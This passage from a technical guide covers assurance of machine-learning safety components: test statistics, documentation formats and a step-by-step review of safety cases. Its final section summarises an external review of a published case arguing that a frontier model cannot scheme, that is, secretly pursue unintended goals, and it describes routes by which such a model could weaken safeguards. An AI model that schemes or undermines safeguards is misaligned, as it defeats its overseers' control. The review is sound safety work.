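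The builder has to choose the test beforehand, though. Suppose it plans to test 299 defects, sees one miss and then carries on to 473 without another. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% then has two chances to pass and will do so about 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is about 92%, not 95%. Retraining the classifier on the missed defect and running the same test again is worse, because the test defects have now influenced the model. An assessor should ask how many times the builder ran the test as well as how the last run went.

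#### 299 images of 30 welds

To save money, the company might take about ten pictures of each of 30 defective welds, giving 299 images, and find that the classifier flags every one. But pictures of the same crack share its depth, its angle and the steel around it, so if the classifier finds the crack in one picture, it will very probably find it in the others. If all pictures of a weld always give the same result, the company has only 30 trials, and 30 successes support the claim that the miss rate is at most about 9.5%. If the results for pictures of the same weld have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction for clustered samples makes the 299 images equivalent to roughly 55 independent ones, which support a miss rate of at most about 5%.

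*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. Pictures of separate welds can seem independent but be related in less obvious ways, for example if one welder made all the welds on the same day.

#### Random defects and hard ones

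The formula also assumes that the test defects are a random sample of those in service. AMLAS's verification data are deliberately not random, because the team that collects them is trying to break the model. Adelard also accepts that test data may have a different mix of cases from the training data in order to represent the items of concern. The company needs both a random set of test defects to estimate the miss rate and a hard set to look for weaknesses.

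A perfect score on the hard set is not necessarily better evidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a lack of failures may only show that the "difficult" cases were not difficult for the software. People who choose hard welds to test a classifier will tend to choose welds that are hard for people.

### What the error rates mean in use

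A classifier of this kind gives each film a score and flags those above a threshold. The threshold sets the operating point, which is the combination of misses and false alarms. Suppose the plant makes 100,000 welds, 100 of them defective, and the classifier misses 1% of defects and flags 5% of sound welds.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective welds | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Sound welds | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
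| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

The classifier misses one defect and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about one flag in 51 marks a real defect. A higher threshold might cut the false alarm rate to 1% and raise the miss rate to 5%, giving 999 false alarms and five missed defects. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed defect does and on how many false alarms inspectors can take before they stop paying attention.

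Builders often report one number that sums up performance over all thresholds, such as the area under a curve of hits against false alarms. Burton considers such measures of limited use for safety, since misses and false alarms can have very different consequences. The plant will run at one threshold, which the company has to set before the final test. To measure false alarms, the company also needs films of welds without defects.

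#### Adding the inspector

The company's argument does not count defects that inspectors find after the classifier has missed them. Suppose the company now wants to count them, and an inspector misses 10% of defects. The two would together miss 0.1% of defects if their errors were independent, but 0.5% if the inspector missed half of what the classifier missed. In a million welds with 1,000 defects, one defect would go undetected in the first case and five in the second.

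Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why two versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs even when different teams write them entirely separately. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the other version is more likely to fail too. The same reasoning applies here when two parties work separately.

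The effect can be large. Suppose 2% of defects are faint. The classifier misses half of the faint ones and none of the others, which gives its overall miss rate of 1%. The inspector also misses half of the faint ones and about 9% of the rest, which gives an overall miss rate of 10%. Even if the two judge each faint defect independently, both miss 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of all defects, five times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

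The company can avoid the assumption by testing the classifier and inspector together. To claim a joint miss rate of at most 0.5%, it would need to test them on 598 defects and find none that both missed. For 0.1%, it would need 2,995. Testing each separately would take fewer defects, but the company would then be guessing at the joint miss rate, which matters most.

### Where testing runs out

Some systems have much stricter targets. For equipment whose failure could be catastrophic, civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one such failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at about 10%, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

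If failures occur at a constant rate r, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−rt). For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than r, that chance must be at most 0.05, so t must be at least about 3/r. If r is one failure per billion hours, the builder needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

Testing many copies at once doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Finding and fixing faults during testing makes little difference, because the common faults show up first and each remaining one tends to take longer to find.

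Faster computers have changed this somewhat. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject and accepted that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing. The main doubts are then whether the simulated tests are realistic and whether the program that marks the results is right. The welding company has already had the second problem, because its labels came from films that did not show the angled cracks. Its classifier can process a film quickly, so computing time is no obstacle, but collecting 2,995 real defects may take years.

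Standards have not resolved this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the top integrity level, while another recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate the reliability required at that level through such testing.

### What builders use instead

#### Architecture

A builder can combine several moderately reliable parts so that a dangerous failure requires all of them to fail together. This works well against hardware wearing out. For design faults, Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written versions of a program improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at these levels, because that would take as much testing as confirming the reliability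 of the whole system.

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, develops an approach that does not require measuring the dependence between two channels. In Littlewood and Rushby's original version, one channel is reliable and the other is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. If the first fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the second contains any fault, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The multiplication is valid because the second figure is the chance that a fault exists, not how often it causes a failure. A learned model could only be the first channel, because nobody would seriously suggest that it is free of faults. The forklift's laser scanner might serve as the second channel, but the weld inspection has no equivalent.

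#### Process evidence

Builders also cite how carefully they worked as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini quantify how much confidence a development method can justify. If all n products made with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones are known to have met their targets.

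In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what following its practices shows about reliability. They suggested that good practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has a particular low failure rate. If they are right, process evidence is worth less for machine learning, because developers can't realistically expect a model to be free of faults.

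#### Prior belief and operating data

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as data come in. Justifying the starting belief in full detail is difficult. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 75% confidence that the builder has met its target. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the method updates every starting belief that fits the evidence and reports the worst result.

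Suppose an assessor has confidence a that the classifier's miss rate is at most a target e, and the company wants to claim a looser limit b. After n defects without a miss, the lowest confidence in the claim is

a(1 − e)^n / [a(1 − e)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

With a target miss rate of 0.1% and a claimed limit of 1%, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs 83 defects to reach 95% confidence. One who starts 75% confident needs 204, and one who starts 50% confident needs 326. The most doubtful assessor needs more than the 299 defects the ordinary test requires, because the method assumes that if the classifier fails to meet its target, its miss rate is only just above the limit, where it is hardest to detect.

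One objection is that the result depends heavily on the starting belief. Starting at 90% rather than 75% makes a difference of 121 defects, yet the choice between them may rest on an expert's impression of the development team. With stricter targets, the data hardly affect the result. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must already believe it before testing begins.

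Passing more tests can reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao model an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. As passes accumulate, it becomes more plausible that the tests are too easy or that the marking misses failures, and confidence in a strict limit on the failure rate eventually falls. For simple software that might have no faults, confidence levels off instead. By their formula, an assessor who starts with 70% confidence that the software is perfect, and sees a 10% chance that results tend to repeat one another, cannot exceed 87.5% confidence however long testing continues.

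Operating data also need to be detailed enough to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a vehicle monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening for no reason. If the monitor never fails, a log that doesn't distinguish the two is good enough. After a single failure, an assessor using such a log can regain confidence if enough successes follow. But if the log records the type of failure, and the assessor has no evidence that a good monitor would ever fail that way, worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there. The less detailed log therefore makes the monitor look better than the evidence justifies. For confidence to recover, the assessor needs to justify a minimum rate for each type of failure that even a good monitor would have.

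The type of failure isn't always clear. If a monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, someone has to reconstruct, usually in a simulation, what would have happened without the braking. In their calculations, Salako and Muhammad treat the resulting failure labels as correct and successive decisions as independent, which they concede is an approximation at best.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, some respected engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether and regard calculating them as a waste of money and an invitation to self-delusion. Others use the impossibility of testing to defend the existing aviation standards, which set very low failure rates and then accept other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that if a calculation shows little ground for confidence, it is useful to know that before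 a system goes into service. This seems right, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a measurement.

### Scarce data, robustness and explanations

#### Synthetic data

When real examples are rare or dangerous to collect, builders alter existing ones or generate new ones. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of rotating a chest X-ray in one-degree steps so that a model learns to cope with tilted images. Rotating an X-ray of a weld in the same steps, up to 15 degrees each way, gives 30 more images, but they all show the same defect, so they count as hardly more than one trial when estimating the miss rate.

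If most of the defects in the training set are generated and most of the sound welds come from a real scanner, the classifier may also learn to tell generated images from scanned ones instead of defective welds from sound ones. It would then do very well on generated test images but badly in the plant. AMLAS therefore requires the builder to identify the differences between simulation and reality and show that they don't matter for safety.

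Tests on synthetic defects provide stronger evidence when the classifier fails than when it succeeds. If specialists agree that a generated crack looks realistic and the classifier misses it, the company has probably found a real weakness. Success carries over to real cracks only if they are as easy to detect as synthetic ones. The company can check this for common defects, because it has plenty of real films of them, but has to assume it for rare ones.

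#### Robustness

Robustness tests change an input slightly and check whether the output stays the same. For some models, a mathematical proof can cover every change up to a certain size, which no number of tests can do. But the proof applies only to small changes to particular images. Hawkins and colleagues say a user learns little about how a model will perform in rain from a proof that it is robust on one image as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06. They find it more useful to vary something physical, such as the amount of blur from dirt on a lens, because a safety engineer can compare the result with conditions in service.

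Exact proofs also become impractical for large models and large images. Dong and colleagues object to the yes-or-no answer, since almost every model will fail somewhere if one looks hard enough. They instead estimate the proportion of inputs near a given point that the model gets wrong, then use the results to calculate its overall probability of error, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in use. That figure can go straight into a safety argument, but it is only as accurate as the estimates of those frequencies, which nobody has for rare defects.

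#### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs that differ from the training data. On the welding company's films, it might catch a pipe that is too thick or a scanner with the wrong settings, and send the film to the two inspectors who work without the classifier. It will probably not help with a faint crack if the film otherwise looks ordinary.

The detector needs its own test. To claim at 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of films from thick pipes, the company needs to test it on 59 independent films of that kind with no misses. These results don't show whether it catches films from a faulty scanner, so the company needs a separate test for each kind of unfamiliar film it can foresee, and it can't test the detector on kinds it can't foresee.

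Some builders use the model's own confidence score instead. The score then has to match how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the defects that the classifier reports with a score of 0.8 should be real. A builder can check this on test data and correct the scores. But the check only establishes an average over those data, and a model can still give a wrong answer a high score when the input is unlike any of them.

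#### Explanations

For images, explanation methods often produce a heat map of the areas an output depended on. Burton classes them as evidence of the model's weaknesses and cautions that they may not directly measure any cause of failure. They are useful for helping engineers find out why the model got certain inputs wrong.

If the heat map for a flagged weld highlights the label in the corner of the film, the classifier may have learned to associate certain labels with bad welds, and the company has a serious problem to investigate. A map that highlights the crack is reassuring about that one flag, provided the map reflects how the classifier really works. In service, the inspector gets maps only for flagged welds, so they don't help with defects the classifier misses.

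## Documenting data, models and components

The truck makers that buy the forklift camera unit and the notified body that examines it depend on the manufacturer's written account of how the person detector was trained and tested. Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have developed different kinds of documents for passing on this information, and neither kind covers everything an assessor needs.

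### Datasheets, model cards, FactSheets and system cards

Three of the machine-learning formats date from 2018, when there was no standard way to document a dataset or a trained model. In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the same for data. Its datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Dataset creators should read all the questions before they collect any data, and answer them as they work.

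Several of these questions would have exposed weaknesses in the welding company's data. One is whether the dataset makes relationships between its items explicit, which would have required the company to record that ten pictures show the same weld. Another is about errors, and a careful answer would have considered whether labels made from films miss angled cracks. Others cover how anyone checked that the sample is representative and whether the creators kept the raw data. But a datasheet is still the creators' own description, and Gebru and colleagues do not intend it for tracking versions or as proof of what a dataset contains.

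*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for each trained model. The record has nine sections, shown here with invented entries for the weld classifier.

| Section | What it asks for | Weld classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Version 2.3, a neural network for images |
| Intended use | Uses, users, and uses outside the scope | Butt welds in steel pipe 10 to 30 mm thick; not for thicker pipe |
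| Factors | Conditions that may affect performance | Type of defect, wall thickness, scanner |
| Metrics | Performance measures, thresholds, uncertainty | Misses and false alarms at the installed threshold |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Films of 473 defects and of sound welds |
| Training data | The same details, where possible | Films from the company's own archive |
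| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Miss rate for cracks, and for cracks in thick walls |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks to people, mitigations | A missed crack could burst a pipe |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests | Very few examples of some rare defects |

Model cards were mainly meant to break down a model's results by group. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, which an overall accuracy figure does not reveal. Mitchell and colleagues' example card, for a smile detector, gives four error rates by age and gender, and shows that the detector misses men's smiles more often than women's.

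The card has two weaknesses for safety work. Its section on training data may give only a few basic facts if the data are proprietary. Its accuracy also depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend combining it with other checks, such as third-party audits.

*FactSheets*, by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018), widens the subject to the complete AI service that a customer buys, which may contain many models. They argued that a system built from safe components can still be unsafe, and that some safe systems contain unsafe components. A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance, including the scenarios the supplier tested and how the service may respond to untested ones. The format copies the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier tests its own product and declares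 that it meets a standard. Arnold and colleagues hoped that precisely defined measures would let customers repeat the tests, making "onerous" third-party testing unnecessary. But a customer could repeat the welding company's test only with the company's films, which it has good reason to keep hidden from developers.

Model cards are now the main form of documentation on Hugging Face, a public site that hosts almost three million models. AI companies call their reports on new releases system cards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), these describe the properties and risks of a whole system, although many people also call them model cards. They have gone beyond the original idea of a model card. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) examined 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some cards focus on what a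 model can do and others on safety tests. Companies often run different tests, or the same test under different settings, so the results are hard to compare.

Developers still publish model cards for single components. In November 2026 OpenAI published one, with evaluation details, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this rare in a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers.

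### Safety manuals and Annex IV

Suppliers of conventional safety components write a safety manual instead, which IEC 61508 requires. It must contain everything about a component's functional safety that a buyer needs to build a compliant system around it. Myklebust's *Purchasers and integrators of safety components and products* lists some of the contents for hardware: a functional specification, the identity of the hardware and software, constraints, failure modes, failure rates, the failures that the diagnostics detect, and the ways the diagnostics can fail.

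For the camera unit, the specification might require a stop signal within 200 milliseconds of a person coming closer than three metres. One constraint might be a minimum light level. The camera can freeze on an old picture, its lens can get dirty, and the detector can miss a person. A time-stamp check will detect the frozen picture. A check for dirt will catch most dirty lenses, but the manual should also explain when that check fails. No diagnostic will reliably catch the missed person, and here the hardware format fits a learned model badly. The supplier can give a measured miss rate and the conditions that raise it, but not a complete list of the situations where the detector fails.

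Other industries use different names for the safety manual. ISO 26262 and the European railway standards do not mention one, but a railway safety case includes "safety-related application conditions", which set out what the next party must do to keep the case valid. Myklebust also advises buyers to check the user manual for strange restrictions, such as a ban on using function A after function B when some variable is below 6. Such restrictions can mean that the developers found a fault late and restricted use in the manual instead of fixing it. A certificate is usually a single page, so the buyer should also ask for the supporting report and check its assumptions and limits.

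Annex IV of the EU's AI Act sets out the technical documentation for high-risk AI, which machinery will need only through the Commission's delegated act. As Locherer and colleagues summarise it, the file covers:

- the system's purpose and how it fits into the larger product
- its parts and the methods used to build it, including algorithms, data requirements and tests
- how it works and how people monitor it, with its abilities and limits
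- why the builder chose its performance measures
- the risk management system
- changes over the system's life

The builder must keep this file up to date after the product goes on sale. The Machinery Regulation's own Annex IV requires the risk assessment, test results and, for safety controls driven by data, a description of the system's capabilities and limitations.

The technical documentation required by the AI Act covers much more than a safety manual, but it is for the authorities and the notified body, and the truck maker may never see it. A builder can avoid writing everything twice. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposes covering the EU requirements in an extended model card and a separate data card, so that developers document for certification as they work.

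### What a good model card leaves out

The table lists the information an assessor would still lack after reading a complete and honest model card for the weld classifier, and which document could supply it.

| Topic | In the model card | Still missing | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Risks in general terms | The accidents possible in this plant, and how a missed defect leads to them | Hazard study, risk management file |
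| Allocated requirements | The miss rate achieved | The miss rate the plant can tolerate, and the reason | System safety case |
| Test independence | The test data and why the builder chose them | Who collected the data, whether developers saw them, how many times the test ran | Test log |
| Failure behaviour | Error rates under various conditions | What the inspector sees when the classifier crashes or is late, and which failures the software notices | Safety manual |
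| Configuration identity | A version number | The exact weights, threshold, image processing and hardware | Safety manual, bill of materials |
| Conditions of use | Intended and excluded uses | Measurable limits, and what happens to a film outside them | Safety manual, operating procedure |

Most of the gaps exist because a model card describes a model, whereas hazards and requirements depend on where the model is used. A classifier could have the same card in a nuclear plant as in a brewery. Test independence is an exception, because the model's developer knows how independent the tests were and could easily add this to the card.

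### How complete the documents are in practice

Many public models have little documentation or none. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card. The median length of 1,247,149 cards was about 238 words, less than a page. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards more closely and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and performance measures. About 60% listed uses outside the model's scope, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how someone could understand the model's outputs.

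In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool collects whatever it can find about a model into a standard file and scores the file's completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.3 and the highest 68.7. The files named a dataset for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%.

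Most of these models generate text, so the figures for image classifiers are more relevant to the welding company. Erfan and colleagues' results for the 1,082 image classifiers add up to 84% with a documented dataset, 20% with limitations and only 4% with a safety-risk assessment. The tool also reported no stated intended use for any of the 97,940 models. This is hard to believe, because many cards have a section with that title. Erfan and colleagues concede that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The low figures for limitations and safety may partly reflect the same problem.

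Dataset documentation has a similar bias. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators best documented what their datasets were for and gave the least information about how they collected and processed the data. Assessors need those collection and processing details to judge whether the data match the operating conditions.

The large AI companies do not do much better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score was 41, with IBM at 95 and two companies at 14. Every company published a log of changes to its model, but eight disclosed nothing about the size, composition or availability of their training data, and none adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test data. Without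 that figure, a reader can't tell how much of a good test result is due to leakage.

The average had been 58 a year earlier. Comparing the two averages exaggerates the decline, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

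Products built on these models also have gaps in their documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. It found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four products.

All these studies looked at public documents. A supplier may give a paying customer much more, and few of the models on Hugging Face are meant for safety functions. Even a complete model card is weak evidence that the model is good. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the cards of 500 models with the models' test performance and found only a weak link.

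### When the builder cannot get the records

Suppose the welding company built its classifier by downloading a model that somebody else had trained on millions of ordinary photographs, then training it further on weld films. This takes less data and time than training from scratch, but the company has no records of the original training and nobody to ask about it. A company that buys a finished model can ask its supplier, but may not get an answer.

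Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at ten organisations that develop or use large language models. About half wanted to know the design decisions behind a model. Interviewees said these are hard to report because development moves fast, disclosure could help attackers, and companies have secrets to protect. Quality assessors also lacked information. They needed to know about customers and end users to test a model properly, but could not reach them from their position. The camera company has the same problem if no truck maker describes the halls where its forklifts drive.

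Public disclosure laws help only a little. California and the EU require developers of large models to summarise their training data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the practices, standards and reasons behind the data stay hidden. For example, a summary might list where photographs came from but not why the developer discarded some of them.

The builder can try to get the records through the contract by asking, before it signs, for a safety manual, test logs, known failures and notice of every change. The supplier can meet some of these requests easily, and the builder has the most influence before it has paid. The nuclear trial showed that suppliers may object on intellectual property grounds. The builder also can't get records that nobody kept, and a small company has little power over a large supplier.

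If secrecy is the only obstacle, the supplier can open its records to the assessor alone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that AI companies using their own unreleased models publish a short report and give a fuller one to regulators or trusted evaluators. Locherer and colleagues note that a notified body assessing a system under the AI Act may get access to the datasets and the model, and may ask for more evidence. Since July 2026 this no longer applies directly to machinery, so the camera company would probably need its supplier's agreement. However, the builder doesn't see the records, so it can't use them to design better safeguards and has to rely on the assessor to notice whatever matters for its product.

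Fresh testing needs no cooperation beyond access to the model. The welding company can test the finished classifier on several hundred of its own defects, and the result will apply to its own films and scanner, unlike the supplier's records. The company should use films that have never been public, because the original developers may have trained on anything they could download. Tests show how often the classifier fails on the sample, but they are unlikely to reveal a rare weakness that came from the original data.

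The last option is to design the system so that safety does not depend on the model. If a laser scanner can stop the forklift by itself, the detector's training history matters much less. For the welds, the inspectors would have to meet the safety target without the model. This is the safest choice when nobody can explain where a model came from, but it can remove much of the reason for buying one.

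The weld classifier needs fresh testing, because even perfect records of the original training would not show how well it finds cracks. Contract terms matter most for a model that runs on the supplier's computers, since the supplier could replace it the day after the test. A downloaded model stays the same if the company keeps its own copy.

### Pointing to the exact version

A test result applies only to the version tested. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with versions 1 and 5 of a program that detects toxic comments. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. A model card without a version number could mislead readers about either. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites an earlier study that recommended adding version and attribution categories to documentation standards.

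Traceability means that a reader can follow each claim to its evidence, and from there to the model, data and settings that produced it. The welding company has relabelled its test films, so if a report refers only to "the weld test set", nobody can tell whether the classifier passed against the old labels or the new ones. The entry for claim 3.1, that the classifier met its limit on the test films, should therefore identify:

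- the file of weights
- the threshold and the image-processing settings
- the list of test films and the version of the labels
- the program that ran the test, and the hardware
- the report, with its date and the tester's name

Two different files can both end up named "final", so each file needs a hash as well as a name. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an assessor can check that the installed weights are the ones that were tested by calculating the installed file's hash and comparing it with the one in the test report. The outputs may still differ if the image processing has changed, which is why the list includes the settings.

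A bill of materials collects such identifiers in a machine-readable file. Companies already use them to list the parts of ordinary programs, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have begun to cover AI. In CycloneDX, the format Erfan and colleagues studied, the file has its own serial number and version. It lists the model as a component with a name, version and package URL (a standard address for a software package). It can also hold the licence, the datasets, parts of the model card, and links to papers and source code. If the assurance case refers to these entries, a program can find every claim that depends on a given dataset.

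Someone can still write a false bill of materials. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates the bill while the model trains. It records hashes of the data and the model and adds a digital signature, so a reader can detect later changes. Other tools use special hardware to tie the finished model to its training data and settings. These methods can show which films the company used, but not whether the films are representative or the labels correct.

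Software can also write the descriptive parts. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* covers the use of a language model for this. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes a tool for regulators' test programmes. The tool uses a language model to turn a questionnaire into a machine-readable "AI System Card", which people can correct. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because answering the questions makes people think about their data while they can still change it.

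Erfan and colleagues found that nearly all of the 97,940 files had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. Their results support dividing documentation between software and people. Software should record versions and hashes, since people copy them wrongly or forget them. The people who decided to discard a film or chose a threshold have to explain why.

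## Reviewing a case step by step

An assessor rarely has time to check everything, so the order of the work matters. Test results are of little use until the assessor knows which system the builder tested and what decision depends on it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable order. In it, outside reviewers explain how they examined a published case for a frontier model.

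Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that the model could not do severe harm even with bad goals, which is easier to show than that its goals are good. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and how people are running it, and being able to use that knowledge. It then argued that tests show the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

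Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, but for some it was their first safety case. After background reading, each read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the team discussed it. This order makes it less likely that everyone settles on the same few doubts.

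### Which decision the case supports

An assessor needs to know what the builder will do if the case is accepted, because that affects how much evidence the case needs. The welding company could justify a trial of its classifier with fairly little evidence if two inspectors also read every film without the classifier's help, but it would need much more evidence to rely on the classifier.

The reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case could not tell what it was for. The model card cites the case, which suggests that it played some part in the release, but a later version of the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers thought of 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They judged the case as support for a deployment decision, which set the standard for the rest of the review. A reader who thinks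 the case was only a research exercise could reasonably find the verdict too harsh.

The assessor should also ask which risks the builder has left to other documents. Google DeepMind's framework treats misuse and misalignment as separate categories, so a harm that involves both could be covered under neither.

### The claim, the system and the period of validity

The headline claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text of the case is narrower, covering only harm through scheming, and more cautious, calling the models "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate and relied on the assumption that human oversight would prevent other kinds of severe harm. They recommended that the company either narrow the claim or argue for the rest of it.

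Google DeepMind also did not define "severe harm" in the case. In another paper it had written that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers answered that until society agrees on one, the developer has to define the term. They set their own threshold, based on a New York law and a British government scale: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

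The system description was missing too. In use, a model may have long-term memory, access to tools, automatic monitors and people who approve its work. The reviewers had to draw up their own description of such a system, with eleven components, and concluded that the company had tested only one of them, the language model itself. That conclusion is slightly unfair, because in some tests the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer. But most of those tests lasted a single session, so they could not show what the model might learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

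The environment was just as unclear. The company said the case covered "internal deployment". This could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The possible damage differs greatly between the two.

Finally, the assessor should ask how long the case holds. Google DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. During that time, the company would be trying to make its models more capable, and situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful. The case therefore needed to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

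### Hazards and severity

An assessor should work out how the system could cause harm before opening the builder's hazard analysis, because it is hard to notice a missing hazard after reading a tidy list. The two lists can then correct each other. (The reviewers could not quite follow this advice, since they had read the whole case before they analysed its hazards.)

Google DeepMind described three ways a scheming model could do damage: sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. The reviewers called this a useful starting point, but they found no log of hazards with causes, consequences and severity, and no argument that these three were the only ones.

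The reviewers' own analysis identified two kinds of route to severe harm. In one, today's model weakens safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this because it is misaligned, or because staff have come to rely on it too much. In the other, a model causes harm directly, either by acting on its own goals or because an employee mistakenly gives it too much access. The reviewers judged that some routes, especially those that begin with an employee's mistake, need neither stealth nor situational awareness. If they are right, these routes could be open even if all the company's test results were correct. They rated their examples of such mistakes as moderately plausible without further safeguards, but they were rating examples they had thought up themselves.

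To decide how strict to be, the reviewers used the three factors that ISO 26262 applies to cars. They found that severity was high, exposure was possibly high and control was uncertain, so they concluded that the case needed the most rigorous kind of evidence. The company had not provided an analysis of these factors.

### Testing the logic

For reading the argument itself, the GSN standard has a four-stage procedure based on work by Tim Kelly. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, summarise it as follows:

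1. Find the claims and trace each one to its evidence.
2. Look for structural faults, such as circular arguments and claims with no support.
3. Check that the wording and context are clear enough for the argument to have one meaning.
4. Ask whether the premises, taken together, are enough for the conclusion.

Each stage depends on the one before and takes more expertise. A reviewer who first has to extract the argument from hundreds of pages may never reach the fourth stage and comment mainly on presentation instead.

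Two of the six reviewers each examined one half of Google DeepMind's argument and then criticised each other's findings. Some faults were structural. For example, the company attached test results directly to claims without explaining why the results supported them.

A more serious problem was the premise that a scheming model needs both abilities to do severe harm. If that is true, it is enough to show that the model lacks one of them. But the reviewers thought that a model with only one could still do severe harm, because its surroundings might make up for the other. They therefore wanted the company to show that the model lacks both, which would make the case stronger but would not address the routes to harm that need neither.

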